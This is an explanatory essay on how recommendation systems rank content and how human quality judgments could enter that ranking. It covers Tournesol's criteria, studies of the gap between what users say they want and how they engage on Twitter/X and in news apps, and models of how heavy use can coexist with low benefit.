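# Recommending content by human quality judgments: criteria, methods and the risk of optimising a narrow signal

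## How recommendation systems choose content, and where human judgments can enter

A recommendation system is software that selects a few items of content, such as videos or posts, from a very large stock and ranks them for a particular user. Such systems produce YouTube's home page, the Facebook feed and TikTok's "For You" page. According to Google's *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube* (2021), YouTube at first ranked videos by popularity and put them on one big trending page for all users. Few people watched them, and most views came from searches or from links shared outside the platform. The present system sorts billions of videos and tries to match each person's interests.

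Most large platforms do this matching by predicting what the user will click on, like, or keep watching. A platform can also ask people which items deserve recommending and use the answers to help rank them. Those people may be ordinary viewers answering a one-question survey, paid raters, or volunteers.

### From candidates to an ordered feed

A recommendation system usually works in four steps. It first selects a manageable number of candidates from all the available items, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows or videos similar to the last one watched. Statistical models trained on past behaviour then predict how the user would respond to each candidate, including the probability of a click or a comment and the expected watch time. The system multiplies each prediction by a number called its ranking weight and adds up the results for each candidate. Finally, it sorts the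 candidates by their totals.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe this weighted sum as the typical core of a ranking algorithm. Their paper grew out of a daylong workshop whose 18 participants represented seven major platforms, three universities and one institute, so it is one of the better public views of a mostly private practice. In symbols, the score of item *i* for user *u* is

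score(*u*, *i*) = *w*₁ · *p*₁(*u*, *i*) + *w*₂ · *p*₂(*u*, *i*) + …

where each *p* is a predicted signal and each *w* its ranking weight. A full production system often has hundreds of further terms, or weights that change with the context.

A small invented example shows how much depends on the weights. Take one user and two videos. Video A has a sensational title: the models give it a 0.20 probability of a click, and a 0.30 probability that this user, if asked, would call it worth their time. Video B is a plain lecture, with a 0.12 probability of a click and a 0.70 probability of a "worth my time" answer. Let the click prediction have weight 1 and vary the weight on the survey prediction:

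| Weight on "worth my time" | Score of A | Score of B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.19 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.47 | B |

The two videos swap places when the weight on the survey prediction passes 0.2. Below that, the formula still includes the prediction, but it doesn't affect which video comes first. A platform can therefore truthfully say that it uses surveys in ranking while most of its feed stays in the order that clicks alone would give.

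Platforms would often like to choose the weights that maximise long-term retention, meaning that people keep coming back, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to find them. Experiments have to be large and long, so a company can test only a small part of the possible combinations. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but they are biased by unobserved differences between users and between sessions, and that bias is hard to remove.

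Human judgments can enter at any of these steps. They can determine which items become candidates. For example, Business Today's *Tired of YouTube recommendations?* reported that in 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, dissatisfied with YouTube's recommendations, built a site called HackerTube from 6,454 videos drawn from discussions on the forum Hacker News. Human judgments can also be one of the predicted signals, as in the example above; five of the seven platforms at the workshop said they already used item surveys this way. Choosing the weights is also a human judgment, usually made by engineers with a target to meet.

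There is one more place, outside the formula. A company also needs measures for deciding whether a change to the ranking was a good one, and Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a platform might be said to "maximise" something:

- The value function is the weighted sum itself.
- Launch objectives decide whether a new feature goes live, usually after an experiment of one or two weeks.
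- Holdback objectives are team goals over six to twelve months. The team measures them against a holdout, a group of users whom the company keeps on the old system.
- Topline objectives, such as daily active users or revenue, are goals for a team or the whole company.

Even if a survey isn't used at the first level, it could matter a great deal at the second if worse answers were enough to block a launch.

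### The kinds of signal

The same paper sorts what platforms measure into six groups.

| Signal | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | A user's action on an item | Click, like, comment, watch time |
| Retention | A user's active choice to use the platform | Daily or monthly active users |
| Quality metric | A score for an item, independent of the viewer, where high is clearly good or clearly bad | Informativeness score, spam score |
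| Item-level survey | An answer to a question about one item | "Is this post worth your time?" |
| User-level survey | An answer about the overall experience, or a general attitude | A rating of today's visit to YouTube |
| User control | A setting that changes what the user sees later | Follow, block, "see less like this" |

Many platforms care most about retention, but it is measured for a person over weeks, so a ranking formula can't look it up for a single video. Engagement can be measured for each item, and platforms have enormous amounts of engagement data. Ranking by predicted engagement also works, up to a point. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over the following three months. Twitter users in a long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts per day.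 These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect of predicted engagement, because the ordinary feeds also used many other ranking terms, and the experiments compared the whole ranking system with almost no ranking.

Engagement data has two weaknesses that surveys lack. First, a small fraction of users produces most of it, so a ranking built on clicks and comments mostly reflects those users. Surveys go to a random sample, so their data is sparse but less skewed. Second, an action can be ambiguous. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who "likes" a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys could be responding to the awards, the artist or the dress. With a survey, the platform can ask which.

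User controls let people tell the system directly what to change. Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of users use any control other than following accounts. Companies have since made controls more expressive. HotNews.ro's *Rețelele sociale vor să ne facă un „cadou* describes YouTube's Custom Feeds, which use Google's AI model Gemini to build a separate feed from a written request, and TikTok's sliders for broad topics such as sport or food. The platforms still run the ranking and treat the user's instructions as one signal among several.

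Surveys and quality metrics are less distinct than the table suggests. One viewer's answer to a survey about a video records only that viewer's opinion. Averaging many viewers' answers into a single number produces a quality metric for the video, which the system can use when recommending it to people who were never surveyed.

### YouTube's change of signal in 2012

Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos to maximise clicks. It then switched to a combination of clicks and watch time, because viewers click before they see the video. A click therefore mostly reflects their response to the title and thumbnail, and a disappointing video with a good thumbnail can score as well as a good video. Watch time also depends on the video itself.

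After the change, clicks dropped in the short term and retention rose in the long term. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as public evidence but give no magnitudes, so it supports little more than the direction of the effect. It fits a broader pattern that workshop participants described, in which engagements that take more time, effort or intent tend to contribute more to retention. A launch experiment usually lasts a week or two, and anyone who had judged the change by clicks alone over that period would have called it a failure.

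This was the first well-known case of a platform finding its main signal too narrow and replacing it. The new signal still measured behaviour, and YouTube later added surveys of viewer satisfaction. Satisfaction is also a limited signal. Google (2021) says that if a person reports being very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, YouTube will not necessarily recommend such videos. By then the company was distinguishing between whether people watch a video, whether they are glad they did, and whether it should be shown to more people.

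### Preferences and proxies

A *revealed preference* is one that an observer infers from a person's behaviour. A *stated preference* is one that the person reports when asked what they want or what they think should be recommended. Someone who watches gossip videos until one in the morning reveals a preference for gossip, but may well say they want fewer gossip videos.

A click or a survey answer may not match the person's *volition*, which is what they would prefer to prefer on reflection, rather than what they want in the moment. A quick survey answer can be as impulsive as a click. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021), in *Tournesol*, treat volitions as the more reliable kind of judgment and hope to learn which answers come closest to them, partly from how long people take to respond.

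A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. YouTube used clicks as a proxy for interest. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target when someone optimises it hard. Clicks may be a fair guide to what people find interesting as long as they don't affect which videos get an audience. Once they do, creators have a reason to write titles that attract clicks whatever the video contains, and clicks become a worse measure of interest. Stated preferences are also proxies, so a system that asks people what they prefer is still subject to this problem.

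### Tournesol

Large platforms publish little about their surveys and almost none of the answers. Tournesol, a non-profit research project, is the fullest open example of ranking by human judgment. It scores YouTube videos using volunteers' comparisons and publishes its code, methods and much of its data.

Tournesol began among researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. Lê Nguyên Hoang, one of the founders, told VentureBeat that it came out of five years of discussions with colleagues about the safety and ethics of large-scale algorithms. Hoang also makes science videos for YouTube, and worried about YouTube's recommendations and organised troll campaigns. A few friends built the platform over a year in their spare time, and in April 2021 they created the Tournesol Association to support it.

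The founding paper gives a further reason, which has more to do with training data than with YouTube. Recommendation algorithms learn from what users do and post, and anybody can create accounts and post. Hoang and colleagues argue that no one should trust an algorithm trained on data that nobody controls, because an attacker can steer its results by feeding it misleading examples. They therefore see a large, secure collection of reliable human judgments, which others could use for training, as the first step towards safe algorithms. The project does not need a claim this strong, because a list of good videos can be useful to its readers even if no other algorithm learns from it.

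On Tournesol, a contributor (a person who gives judgments) picks two videos and moves a slider towards the one that should be recommended more widely. This main question asks contributors to put themselves in the position of the algorithm and say what other people should see, whereas a typical platform survey asks viewers about their own experience, for example "Was this worth your time?" Contributors can also compare the videos on nine optional criteria, such as "reliable and not misleading". The software infers individual scores for the videos from each contributor's comparisons, then combines these into one global score per video.

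The global scores reach people through Tournesol's website and its Firefox and Chrome extensions. The extension, which people can use without an account, adds a box of Tournesol's recommendations to the YouTube home page and leaves YouTube's own ranking unchanged. In terms of the six kinds of signal, a global score is a quality metric based on stated preferences. It is the same for every viewer and does not use predictions of clicks or watch time. Visitors to the website can, however, change how much each criterion counts to get a different list.

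In May 2021 Tournesol was a month-old association, and a few contributors supplied most of the ratings. A revised version of the paper *Tournesol* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) reports that by August 2023 over 7,000 contributors had made over 137,000 comparisons covering more than 27,000 videos, and were adding over 2,000 comparisons a week. It also reports that over 7,000 people used the recommendations. The computing ran on one server with four processor cores. The latest published totals, in *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024), are over 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons. If that count dates from the month of the paper, September 2024, contributors had been adding roughly 900 comparisons a week since August 2023, less than half the earlier pace. In May 2026, 1,707 people were using the Firefox extension.

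Even if YouTube held only one billion videos, Tournesol would have scored fewer than four in every 100,000. Its 190,000 comparisons average only about 19 per user and, because each involves two videos, about 11 per scored video. Hoang told VentureBeat that lack of data was by far the project's main limitation.

How much the size matters depends on how the scores are used. Contributors mostly rate videos they already think are especially worth recommending, so the 35,000 are a selected group. A short list of good videos doesn't require scores for the billions that nobody nominated, but ranking a whole feed would require a score, or at least a reasonable estimate, for nearly everything in it.

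## How far behaviour differs from what people say they want

Tournesol's volunteers needed years to make their comparisons, whereas a large platform records clicks and watch time from every user at almost no extra cost. Asking people is worth the trouble only if their answers would put different items at the top than clicks and watch time do. Researchers found a gap between answers and behaviour on Twitter (renamed X in July 2023), in a news app and in a mock feed, but its size depends heavily on which behaviour they measured and what they asked.

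### Tweets that people say they want

The most direct comparison comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users, who each installed a browser extension. It copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for that person, while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

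Participants rated the tweets from Twitter's ranking 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones (the standard deviation measures how much the ratings vary from tweet to tweet). If ratings followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52 times in 100. But participants rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, so a ranked one would be rated higher about 45 times in 100. These conversions are rough because the actual ratings had only three levels.

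People's behaviour strongly favours Twitter's ranked timeline over one sorted by time. Twitter's own experiments showed that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. In April 2023 the ranking combined predictions of ten types of engagement. But such a ranking was barely better than sorting by time at finding tweets that people said they wanted.

The political tweets that the ranking algorithm selected were 0.75 standard deviations angrier than the chronological ones. Across all tweets, the ranked set was more partisan and more hostile to the author's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers reported feeling angrier after reading the ranked set, but also slightly happier.

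Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third timeline. Each tweet got 1 point for a "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". The new timeline consisted of the ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly twenty tweets, with ties broken at random. Nobody used this timeline; the researchers worked out its properties from answers they already had. Compared with Twitter's version, it had happier and less angry tweets, fewer partisan tweets and less political hostility.

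The new timeline was less partisan almost entirely because it held fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it held fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. So a feed that follows stated preferences may, as a side effect, show readers fewer opposing views than an engagement-based feed does.

Changing the tie-breaking rule removed much of this problem. When the researchers broke ties in favour of content less hostile to opponents, hostile content fell sharply and readers saw no more content from their own side than before. A three-point scale produces many ties, so the tie-breaking rule can affect the ranking about as much as the answers do.

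Milli and colleagues contrast their result with work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who found that ranking by stated preference exposed people less to their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. Politics may differ because people favour their own side on reflection as well as on impulse.

The pool held only twenty tweets, half of them supplied by the engagement-based ranking, so it may not have included civil tweets from opponents. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats (56%, against 43% in a 2020 national survey). They also had to consider every tweet, whereas a normal user scrolls past most of them. The measured gap could also be too small, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so the algorithm influences the chronological timeline too.

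### Likes and replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their general values rather than about single posts. They recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values from a standard psychological theory, such as caring, tradition and societal security. The researchers tuned a language model on human annotations and used it to label the values each post expressed.

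The researchers then compared the lists by rank correlation, where 1 means that two lists put the 19 values in the same order, −1 means the opposite order, and 0 means no relation. The values in posts from followed accounts had a correlation of 0.302 with the user's own values. The values that X's ranking tended to promote from among those posts had a correlation of −0.150. People tended to follow accounts whose posts expressed values they cared about, but the ranking then favoured posts expressing values they cared less about.

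The extension also recorded what participants did over the next 24 hours, so the researchers could check each kind of engagement separately.

| Rank correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |
| Posts the ranking promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |

Likes and reposts agree with stated values about as well as the choice of accounts does, but replies agree less well, presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagements, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking gave the predicted chance of a reply up to 27 times the weight of the predicted chance of a like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, the ranking shows them more such posts, and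 they reply again.

The evidence for this loop is thin. The engagement data consist of 961 events from 149 people, and only about 65 of those events are replies. A second study by the same team found the same difference between the parties, but with a slightly positive correlation for Republicans (0.037). Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026), and the paper leaves the causal test to future work.

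X has also changed its ranking since 2024. 404 Media quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, as saying that angry replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". Bier said X had recently given predicted replies a fifteenfold boost when the post came from a friend, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If that is right, X removed much of its ragebait by reweighting a behavioural signal, without surveying users.

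The correlations may also not show whether people want the posts in their feeds. Someone who values caring may not want a feed full of posts that express it, and may prefer to read about hospitals that neglect their patients. A mismatch between people's values and the posts they see is therefore weaker evidence that they don't want those posts than a "no" when they are asked about the tweet itself.

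### What news readers choose

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 to compare what they engage with and what they say they want. Participants first had one minute with a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and were told to react instinctively. Half the posts came from low-quality sources, such as conspiracy or highly partisan pages. Participants then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted similar content in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to the high-quality sources, but in the timed feed they had engaged with both kinds about equally.

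The final sample was only 20 people, and the researchers chose them because they showed a gap between their behaviour and their stated preferences. They screened out four people without a gap because they wanted to interview people about it, and its existence was already well documented. Going by the attrition figures, 34 of the 38 people who passed the other checks had a gap, but the bar was low. People only had to engage with low-quality content in the timed feed and then give that category one coin or none. The tasks also differed in more than the kind of preference they recorded, because one rewarded speed and the other encouraged people to think about an ideal.

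In the interviews, the 20 participants built a feed for an invented person from a set of 15 posts. Their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Yet they contained about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, which seems to conflict with the re-ranking result on Twitter. The results may differ because Kim's participants were designing a feed for someone else and knew they had to explain their choices, whereas Milli's were saying what they wanted to see themselves.

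*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) used six months of logs from a mobile news app to compare the news categories that 698 readers had selected as interests with the categories they clicked. For 77.22% of readers, the most-clicked category was among their stated interests. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most readers like the same popular categories. When Park compared each reader's clicks with someone else's stated interests, the figure was still 61.54%.

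A stricter measure compares each reader's three most-clicked categories with their stated interests, dividing the number of categories in both lists by the number in either. The average was 0.228, compared with 0.161 when the interests were shuffled. Stated interests therefore help predict what readers click, but they leave most of the detail unexplained.

The average of 0.228 makes the gap look larger than it is, partly because the measure penalises long lists. A reader who ticked ten categories would score only 0.3 even if their three favourites were all among them. Sparse data also lowers the average, which rises to 0.300 among readers with at least five clicks. Clicks are also an imperfect record of choice. About 65% came from the app's headline areas, so they partly reflect what the app showed everyone, and the logs don't record whether anyone read the article. Park warns against treating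 the gap as a failure of the app, since breaking news and ordinary browsing would produce one anyway.

### How more use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with the example of a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love chips, or may wish the host would take them away. A host who looks only at how much guests eat will refill the bowl in both cases, which would usually be the right decision if it held salad.

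Their model gives a user two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item just consumed, and if it likes the item, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and it foresees what the impulsive self will do. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
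- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead, per item.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. The paper calls this property "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Afterwards the user gets no value and loses *W* per item, but can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self, which takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Adding the phases gives

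expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both are zero.

Take *v* = 2 and *W* = 1. The table shows what happens when the platform changes its content in different ways.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
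| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.889 | 9 | 9 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| At the limit | 0.833 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these rows have sessions of nine items, but with benefits of 9 and 1. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps increasing *p* because sessions keep getting longer, the user eventually gets nothing out of the visit. If it then increases *p* slightly more, the user quits altogether, having been most active just beforehand. The platform in this model wants to make its users happy, so it fails because it misreads their behaviour, and would do so even if it had no interest in profit.

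Moreish content can also be better content. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 2 + *p*, and *q* stays at 0.8. As *p* increases, benefit rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, at *p* ≈ 0.55 and about 6.2 items per session. Sessions then keep lengthening to about 14.5 items, where the benefit is again zero. Longer sessions are a good guide to benefit up to that peak, but the session data don't show where the peak is.

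This result is theoretical, so it shows what could happen but not how often it does. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, which anyone who thinks behaviour is better evidence of what users want would dispute.

### The case for trusting behaviour

Such a defender could accept every number in these studies and still draw the opposite conclusion, because a gap between answers and behaviour doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Perhaps people say they want fact-checks and science because they would like to be that kind of person, or because it sounds respectable. A participant can give ten coins to science posts without then having to read them. Kim and colleagues used invented readers in their interviews partly to reduce this kind of bias, but the survey that measured the gap had no such protection.

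Spending an hour on a platform takes up a person's time, so behaviour is harder for one person to fake than an answer, although anyone who runs a network of automated accounts can easily produce clicks. Behaviour also changes with circumstances. A reader who never selected "weather" as an interest will still click on a hurricane warning, and that click isn't a lapse of self-control.

Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences, which is why engagement remains the main target of ranking. Even where a platform lets users state their preferences by building a custom feed, only a small fraction ever do, according to *Compass* (2026), a paper on prompting users to reflect while they scroll. This low uptake doesn't show that most people are content with what they get, because building a feed from scratch is a lot of work.

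Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that systems trained on behaviour favour fast, emotional responses, in part because these are more frequent and more consistent than considered ones and so easier to predict. The X data fit this only partly, because the common responses there agreed with people's values and the mismatch came from a rare response with a very large weight.

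In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction, which they had not asked for. The rise in engagement can't settle whether behaviour shows what people want, because both sides of that argument expect it from a feed built to maximise engagement.

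Polling provides better evidence for defenders of algorithmic feeds, because the heaviest social media users say they prefer such feeds. In the 2026 figures in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, Americans as a whole prefer chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. If use were mainly compulsive, these users should regret the feeds most, since they have the most experience of them, yet they say they like them.

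Age may explain part of this. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of 1,156 US adults, those under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological ones by 57% to 16%. The under-30s also used social media more, with 43% reporting at least five hours a day, against 13% of older adults. Selection could also explain part of it, since people who dislike algorithmic feeds have a reason to use them less. People can also misjudge a whole feed, as participants in the X study did when they thought the ranking matched their values better than it did.

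### What could separate the two readings

Some results count against a pure version of either view. Milli's participants rejected tweets attacking their own side but kept those attacking their opponents. If they had mainly been giving respectable answers, one would expect them to reject hostile tweets whichever side was the target, so their answers look more like candour. Likes and reposts on X did not clash with people's values, although one would expect them to if behaviour were mainly impulse. A defender of behaviour could reply to this second point that other people can see a repost, so it may be self-presentation too, and two kinds of self-presentation would naturally agree.

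None of the four empirical studies measured benefit independently of both people's answers and their engagement. The closest evidence comes from earlier experiments, cited by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. Those people did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. This counts against equating time spent with benefit, but the experiments concerned social media as a whole, so they can't show which posts a better ranking would promote.

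Return visits may be more informative than session length. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a user who keeps coming back expects to gain something, though the visits don't show how much. Long experiments on retention use this kind of evidence.

A platform can start surveying users before the dispute is settled, as long as it believes their answers deserve some weight. On Twitter in 2023, the engagement-based ranking reflected very little of what users said they wanted. Using survey answers would probably help most with political content, where that ranking did worse than sorting by time. A platform can't ask about every item, so it would have to survey a small sample and predict the answers for the rest.

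A platform that ranked content by stated preferences would also have to choose which question to ask people. Milli's participants judged single tweets, Epstein's described their values, Kim's imagined an ideal feed and Park's readers ticked topics. These are all stated preferences, but they may not agree, since the same person could easily want a tweet that had no place in their ideal feed.

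## What quality criteria measure

A quality criterion is a named standard by which people judge items, such as "reliable and not misleading". The choice of criterion matters because the same video can score well on one and badly on another. Someone may enjoy a conspiracy film, feel that it was worth two hours, and still not want YouTube to show it to anyone else. Survey designers could ask about any of these three opinions, and their choice would determine whether the answers moved the film up or down in recommendations.

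### Tournesol's ten criteria

Tournesol has one default criterion and nine optional ones. The second column of the table paraphrases the definitions that Hoang and colleagues published in 2021. The other columns are an interpretation, and it is often unclear whether a criterion concerns viewers, content or society.

| Criterion | What a high-scoring video should do | Mainly about | What it leaves out |
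|---|---|---|---|
| Should be largely recommended (default) | Deserve one of the few places in a recommendation list | Society | The reasons for the judgment |
| Reliable and not misleading | Give nearly all viewers a better picture of the world, despite their biases | Viewers | Whether the subject matters |
| Important and actionable | Present facts and arguments with major consequences, and plans that would have a large effect | Society | Whether the facts are right |
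| Engaging and thought-provoking | Attract a larger audience and make people curious or ready to question their beliefs | Viewers | Whether they end up better informed |
| Encourages better habits | Motivate viewers to grow and improve themselves | Viewers | Which habits are better |
| Clear and pedagogical | Help viewers understand everything that leads to the conclusion | Content | Whether the conclusion is true |
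| Layman-friendly | Be accessible to a very large audience | Content | Value to specialists |
| Diversity and inclusion | Celebrate diversity and appeal to minority groups | Society | Accuracy and usefulness |
| Resilience to backfiring risks | Be safe to recommend to all sorts of viewers, with little risk of misunderstanding | Society | How much it helps those who understand it |
| Entertaining and relaxing | Entertain and relax viewers | Viewers | Any lasting benefit |

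The list grew out of ideas about science videos. In *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms* (2020), published before the platform opened, Hoang described a version with five criteria: reliability, pedagogy, importance, engagement and resilience to backfiring. Reliability wasn't enough by itself, because a reliable video about a trivial event doesn't need a large audience. Importance included the size of an idea's effect, so a video arguing for eating less meat might deserve more promotion than one arguing for eating local food. Hoang wanted videos to be engaging partly because of evidence that scientific curiosity counteracts politically motivated reasoning. A video backfired if it left viewers more confident in their biased views.

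Most of the definitions describe effects on other people, which contributors have to guess because they can observe only their own reactions. Those guesses can be wrong even for a criterion that seems simple, like "clear and pedagogical". Hoang cites research by Muller on physics videos that were correct and seemed well taught but didn't reliably teach the concepts. Such videos could even make viewers more confident when the content contradicted what they believed. A contributor who found one of these videos clear would score it highly, although by Tournesol's definition it should get a low score.

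Several criteria also combine two qualities that don't always occur together. A horror film may be entertaining but not relaxing, and a video about an approaching disaster that nobody can prevent is important but not actionable. The contributor has to decide which quality counts for more, and the slider doesn't record that decision. The list has no criterion for originality, beauty or craft, so a superb concert recording can score well only as entertainment or through the default criterion.

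### The default criterion and the problem of names

Hoang and colleagues made "should be largely recommended" the default because it comes closest to the decision a recommendation algorithm makes, and because they worried that ten complicated questions would overwhelm new contributors. They later explained that contributors should choose the videos they would more often put in Tournesol's own recommendation box, which has limited space. A good video can therefore lose a comparison if the other video would make better use of that space.

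The disadvantage is that each contributor weighs the relevant qualities privately. One person may prefer a video for its accuracy and another for its jokes, and both move the slider to the same position. The optional criteria can reveal such differences, but only for contributors who fill them in.

Tournesol keeps detailed definitions on a wiki, but Hoang and colleagues warn researchers that most contributors will probably rely on the name of each criterion and their own understanding of it, rather than read the definitions carefully. This hardly matters for "layman-friendly", because the name and the definition mean much the same thing. For "reliable and not misleading", it can change the rating. A contributor going by the name would probably rate a hypothetical video that accurately describes a very rare vaccine side effect as reliable, but the video might do badly under the definition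 because many viewers could come away with an exaggerated idea of the danger. The name "resilience to backfiring risks" means little to anyone who hasn't come across research on persuasion.

Anyone who reuses Tournesol's data should therefore interpret each rating by the criterion's name rather than its definition. If a project needs raters to follow its definitions, it has to put those definitions on the rating page and keep them short enough to read.

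### Which criteria overlap

Hoang and colleagues published correlations between the criteria in 2021, using data from late May of that year. They found that most pairs were only weakly correlated, but described "reliable and not misleading", "clear and pedagogical" and "resilience to backfiring risks" as somewhat redundant. "Important and actionable" and "encourages better habits" were also quite strongly correlated.

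Some of this overlap comes from the definitions. A video that improves nearly everyone's picture of the world, whatever their biases, must be one that few people misunderstand, so reliability and resilience to backfiring are nearly the same. Clarity is different, because someone can explain a false theory clearly. Clear but false videos may be rare on Tournesol, where contributors mostly rate videos they like. But a correlation is an average across videos, and a separate reliability criterion is most useful for these exceptions.

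The correlations fell when the researchers looked only at the top 10% of videos. They had expected this because of *Berkson's paradox*, in which two qualities look less positively related among items selected for a combination of them than they are in general. For example, if 25 videos have marks from 1 to 5 for clarity and for reliability, with one video for each possible pair of marks, the two qualities are unrelated overall. The three videos with the highest totals have marks of 5 and 5, 5 and 4, and 4 and 5. Among these three the correlation is −0.5, because a video that falls short on one quality needs full marks on the other to be selected.

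Selecting videos by their total score also lowers the correlation between qualities that really do go together. Suppose scores on two criteria follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. Among the 10% of videos with the highest totals, the correlation is about −0.33. If the correlation across all videos is 0.8, it is about 0.21 in the top 10%. The effect on any one pair is weaker when the selection also depends on other qualities, as it presumably does on Tournesol.

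Two criteria that look redundant across Tournesol's whole collection may still separate the best videos from one another, and those are the videos users mostly see. The collection is itself a selection from YouTube. In 2024 Hoang and colleagues assumed, when setting the scale of the scores, that only 15% of the rated videos were less recommendable than a random YouTube video. The criteria may therefore be more strongly correlated on YouTube as a whole than on Tournesol. Platforms have a similar difficulty with their own data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a feed ranks items by both quality and predicted engagement, platforms can't tell from the items users see how the two are related in general.

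Hoang and colleagues also found more than 50 *Pareto-optimal* videos, those that no other video beat on every criterion. The number is high mostly because there are so many criteria. A rival has to be better on all ten, so an otherwise poor video stays unbeaten if it is the most relaxing one on the site. Among 100 videos with random, unrelated scores, an average of about 5 would be unbeaten with two criteria, 14 with three, 44 with five and 94 with ten.

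Many other videos had a Pareto rank of 3 or less, meaning they would become unbeaten if at most three others were removed. Hoang and colleagues thought this was probably because contributors preferred to rate good videos. They took the large number of unbeaten videos as a sign that users benefit from choosing how much each criterion counts. With so many unbeaten videos, no one can rank the videos by their ten scores without first deciding how to weigh them.

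A few people supplied most of the ratings in 2021, so the correlations may reflect those people's habits as much as the criteria. The public dataset has since become far larger, but there seems to be no later analysis of the correlations.

### What platforms ask

Tournesol's contributors are volunteers and can fill in ten sliders if they like. A platform that interrupts people while they scroll can usually ask only one short question, so the wording matters a lot. Most of the examples below come from Cunningham and colleagues.

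| Question | Used by | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Is this reel entertaining or funny? | Instagram | Personal enjoyment |
| Is this post worth your time? | Facebook, Instagram | Personal benefit |
| Was this video informative, inspiring, funny or misleading? | YouTube | The viewer's impression of the content |
| Is this kind of post good for the world? | Facebook | Public benefit, in the viewer's opinion |
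| How well does this search result meet the written guidelines? | Google | Agreement with the company's standards |
| Which of these videos should be recommended more widely? | Tournesol | Public benefit, given limited space |

Participants in the industry workshop had often found significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Answers also differed depending on whether they asked if a post angered the respondent or if it would anger other people. Survey researchers have long used indirect questions, which ask about other people, because respondents may be unwilling to admit something about themselves. But respondents may also have to guess how strangers would react. If many people say that a post would anger others and few say that it angered them, they may be hiding their own anger or overestimating other people's.

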